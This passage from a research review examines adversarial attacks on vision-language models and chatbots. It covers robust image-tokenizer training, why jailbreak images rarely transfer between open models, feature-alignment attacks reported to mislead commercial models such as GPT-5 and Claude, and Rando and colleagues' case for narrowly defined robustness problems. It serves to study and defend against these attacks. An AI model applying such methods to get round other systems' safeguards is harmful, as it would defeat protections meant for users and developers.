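| 4/255 | 66.9% | 10.5% | 62.5% | 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 58.3% | 23.6% | 59.1% | 39.4% |
| 12/255 | 50.4% | 25.6% | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 42.3% | 23.6% | 54.6% | 38.6% |

Training at 12/255 gave the best accuracy under attack on both tasks, but it lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on unaltered ImageNet pictures and by 9 on the questions. Training at 16/255 was worse on every measure. The captions may also have lost some detail. For example, the original model described one photograph as a police officer on a motorcycle, while the robustly trained model described him as a motorcyclist.

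These tests used attacks on the whole system. The same models look far more robust against the attack used in training, which targets only the tokenizer. With the tokenizer trained at 4/255, the system classified 62.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly under that attack but only 10.5% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that are optimized against the classifier as well. Testing only with the training attack would have overestimated accuracy under AutoAttack about sixfold.

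Training the tokenizer alone took 1.17 seconds per picture, while training it together with a classifier took 2.56. Joint training did better on the task it was meant for, with 79.4% accuracy under attack at 2/255 compared with 64.4%. But the jointly trained tokenizer did poorly on other tasks. On two tests of finding the right picture for a query, it scored only 32% and 15% on unaltered pictures, while the tokenizer trained alone scored about 60% on both.

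The image problem is therefore far from solved, even in its most restricted form. The best of these tokenizers still fails on three quarters of ImageNet pictures when the attacker can change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255, half the usual limit. Classifiers built for robustness from the start may do better than a tokenizer given one pass of extra training, but Rando and colleagues consider the problem open.

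### Whether a picture that fools one model fools another

How well a picture computed on open models works on a commercial one seems to depend on what the picture is supposed to achieve.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, searched for pictures that would each make models comply with many different requests they should refuse. They studied more than 40 open models. The search always found a picture that worked on the model it was run against, in fewer than 500 steps, but the pictures had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. Optimising one picture against eight models at once took no longer than attacking a single model, but the picture still failed on every model outside the group.

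The picture affected only closely related models. It partly worked on a model that had started from the same parameters as the attacked model and trained on overlapping data, raising a judge model's compliance score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. After two more passes through the training data, the attacked model itself was nearly immune to the picture. Schaeffer and colleagues found pictures that worked almost fully on a model by attacking eight closely related models together. The exception was a model whose connecting network had gone through a separate first stage of training.

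They suggest that a picture may offer too much freedom. There are about 10^104 strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000, but about 10^1,900,000 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. With so many pictures to choose from, a search can easily find one that exploits only the peculiarities of eight models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial pictures carry over between image classifiers, whose inputs also have many pixels.

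Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish changes to the data, which all models receive in the same form, from changes to a model's internal vectors. Suppose one model computes the score w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x. A second model uses the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two models give the same score for every input, so a change to x affects both equally. But if an attacker adds the same δ to each model's internal vector, the first score changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ.

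If w is (1, 0) and δ is (0.1, 0), the first score rises by 0.1. If Q rotates vectors by 90 degrees, Qδ is (0, 0.1) and the second score does not change. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the second effect is typically about 1/√H times the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6%. The chance that a tenth or more of the effect carries over is below three in a billion.

Their experiments mostly fit this account. One used ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Noise added to the pixels worked about as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, but noise added to the hidden layers rarely did. GCG strings computed on two image-and-text models worked on up to 100% of requests in some of the 14 others and on none in the rest.

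Gupta and colleagues treat a picture as a change to the language model's internal vectors, which would explain the failures in 2024. This treatment is debatable because every model receives the same pixels, and by their own definition a changed picture is a change to the data. They also found that pictures carry over between models that represent images in closely matching ways, so similar representations may matter more than the type of input.

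More recent attacks ask for something that different image encoders are likely to have in common. They try to make the model mistake one picture for another. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (multimodal large language models), state the problem as:

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ∑ D_m(x + δ, x_tar), summed over the open encoders m

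D_m measures how differently encoder m represents the altered picture and the target picture x_tar. The method compares the vectors for the whole pictures and for smaller patches. It also varies the brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the change relies less on the details of any one encoder.

Such attacks work on commercial models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

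A result from the tokenizer study may help explain why these attacks carry over while those of 2024 did not. An image tokenizer comes with a decoder that turns tokens back into a picture. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues altered a picture so that its vectors matched those of a target picture, the decoded picture resembled the target. When they attacked the whole classifier to force a chosen label, the decoded picture still looked like the original. Matching vectors changes how the encoder represents the picture, and other encoders may represent the altered picture similarly. Forcing an output can instead exploit quirks in the later layers of one model. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both kinds of attack on the same set of commercial models.

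### What counts as small, noticeable and successful

A limit of 4/255 or 8/255 on pixel changes is easy to state and check, but no edit distance or similarity score limits changes in meaning as clearly. The pixel limit is also meant to keep people from noticing the change. That is a plausible assumption for the attack by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, but they did not ask anyone whether the altered pictures looked different. In text, by contrast, a string of odd tokens is obvious to anyone who reads it.

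Whether an attacker needs to hide a change to the input depends on who the attacker is. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a user who attacks a model directly from an outsider who plants an input for someone else's model to process. The user has nobody to hide the change from, but the outsider may have to get it past the person who opens the email or uploads the picture. A small change to a picture is well suited to that.

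Success was easy to measure when attacks targeted classifiers, because a label is either right or wrong. When a model produces free text, whether an attack succeeded depends on the scoring rule. Carlini and colleagues counted any reply that contained the target word as a success. One such reply, from Vicuna, contained profanity aimed at the user, followed by a statement that it was a joke and an offer to help.

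Attacks that swap one picture for another are usually judged by a similarity score between descriptions. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested its attack on 1,000 pairs of pictures and reports that, at a strict threshold of 0.9 out of 1, it succeeded on 12.1% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.8% against GPT-5.4. The average similarity was 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.41 for GPT-5.4, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably have produced much higher success rates. The rates near 70% that other studies report may therefore reflect looser scoring as well as better attacks. Partial successes are also hard to classify. In one case from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, the models' descriptions of a bird shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features.

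### Why a forbidden output needs no limit on the input

Rando and colleagues argue that the move from classifiers to chatbots changed the problem more deeply than the move from pixels to tokens. An image attack succeeds if the model's label is wrong for the picture it receives:

f(x′) ≠ y(x′)

The correct label y depends on the input, and nobody can check it for millions of altered pictures. Researchers therefore start from a picture x whose label they know and limit the change δ enough to guarantee, at least approximately, that y(x′) = y(x).

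An attack on a chatbot's safeguards succeeds if the output belongs to a forbidden set F:

f(x′) ∈ F

F is the same for every input. If a shop's chatbot must never reveal the staff discount code, revealing it is a failure whether the prompt was one word or a hundred pages. There is no original input to stay close to, so a limit on the distance from it has no purpose.

The perturbation set then becomes all possible inputs, including role play, long conversations and strings of random tokens. Research groups can no longer make their results comparable by agreeing on a perturbation limit such as 8/255. Defenders can no longer search automatically for the worst case, because many of the best attacks come from people who use persuasion or invented scenarios that gradient methods don't find. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model. This would be pointless for a classifier, since anyone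 can ruin a classifier by retraining it, but a chatbot retrained to reveal the code still gives the attacker the code.

Removing the limit also admits trivial attacks, such as a prompt that asks the model to repeat harmful text that the attacker already has.

The image experiments of 2023 show that whether an attack needs a limit on the change depends on its goal, not on whether it uses text. Carlini and colleagues altered the pixels of an image with no effective limit, because the output they wanted was forbidden whatever the image showed. They reported the size of the change only to show how easy the attack was. Some attacks on text still need a limit. A film review must remain positive for the label "negative" to be a mistake, and a mathematics problem must keep its answer. An outsider who has to hide an attack also has reason to limit visible changes.

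Deciding which outputs belong in the forbidden set is a separate problem. A discount code is easy to recognise, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model as the judge. These judges make mistakes, and attackers can fool them too. A defence that filters outputs with a similar model may also score well only because the filter and the judge make the same mistakes.

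### Objections, and the case for narrow problems

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their position, including that the field has finally turned to real security problems. On this view, ℓp limits were always a simplification, and researchers could set similar limits for text, such as a fixed-length prefix, but prefer to study what attackers really do. This is a good reason to study unlimited attacks, but it doesn't make the results easier to compare.

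Another objection is that defence should be easier when the set of forbidden outputs is fixed. An image classifier must output "guacamole" for a photo of guacamole but never for one of a cat, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Some researchers hope to use a model's internal vectors to detect such outputs before the model produces them. Rando and colleagues reply that information can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless parts. Researchers proposed similar detectors for adversarial images, and later attacks defeated them.

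Developers can also combine several safeguards and keep the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users in practice, but outsiders then can't test the system properly. They respond to the claim that newer models are harder to attack by saying that this may be true of typical attacks while the worst case has barely improved. That distinction is sound, but it makes their own claim hard to prove, because nobody can measure how much the worst case has improved without an agreed perturbation set.

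Rando and colleagues propose separating research that exposes real dangers from research meant to advance scientific understanding. The first can be valuable even if its definitions are loose, but the second should choose narrow, formally defined problems, as image researchers did with ℓp limits. If researchers can't solve these, Rando and colleagues see little hope for the broader ones.

The GPT-2 tasks by Carlini and colleagues are an example for text. The attacker controls a fixed number of tokens and tries to make the model output one exact token, so no judge is needed. Because a solution is known to exist, any score below 100% measures a weakness in the search. Without these tasks, Vicuna's resistance to text attacks in 2023 would have looked like robustness.

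Researchers may also spend years on a narrow problem, improving a score that has no bearing on real attacks. Rando and colleagues concede that even narrow problems may prove very hard, as the ℓp problem has, but they argue that progress or failure would at least be visible.
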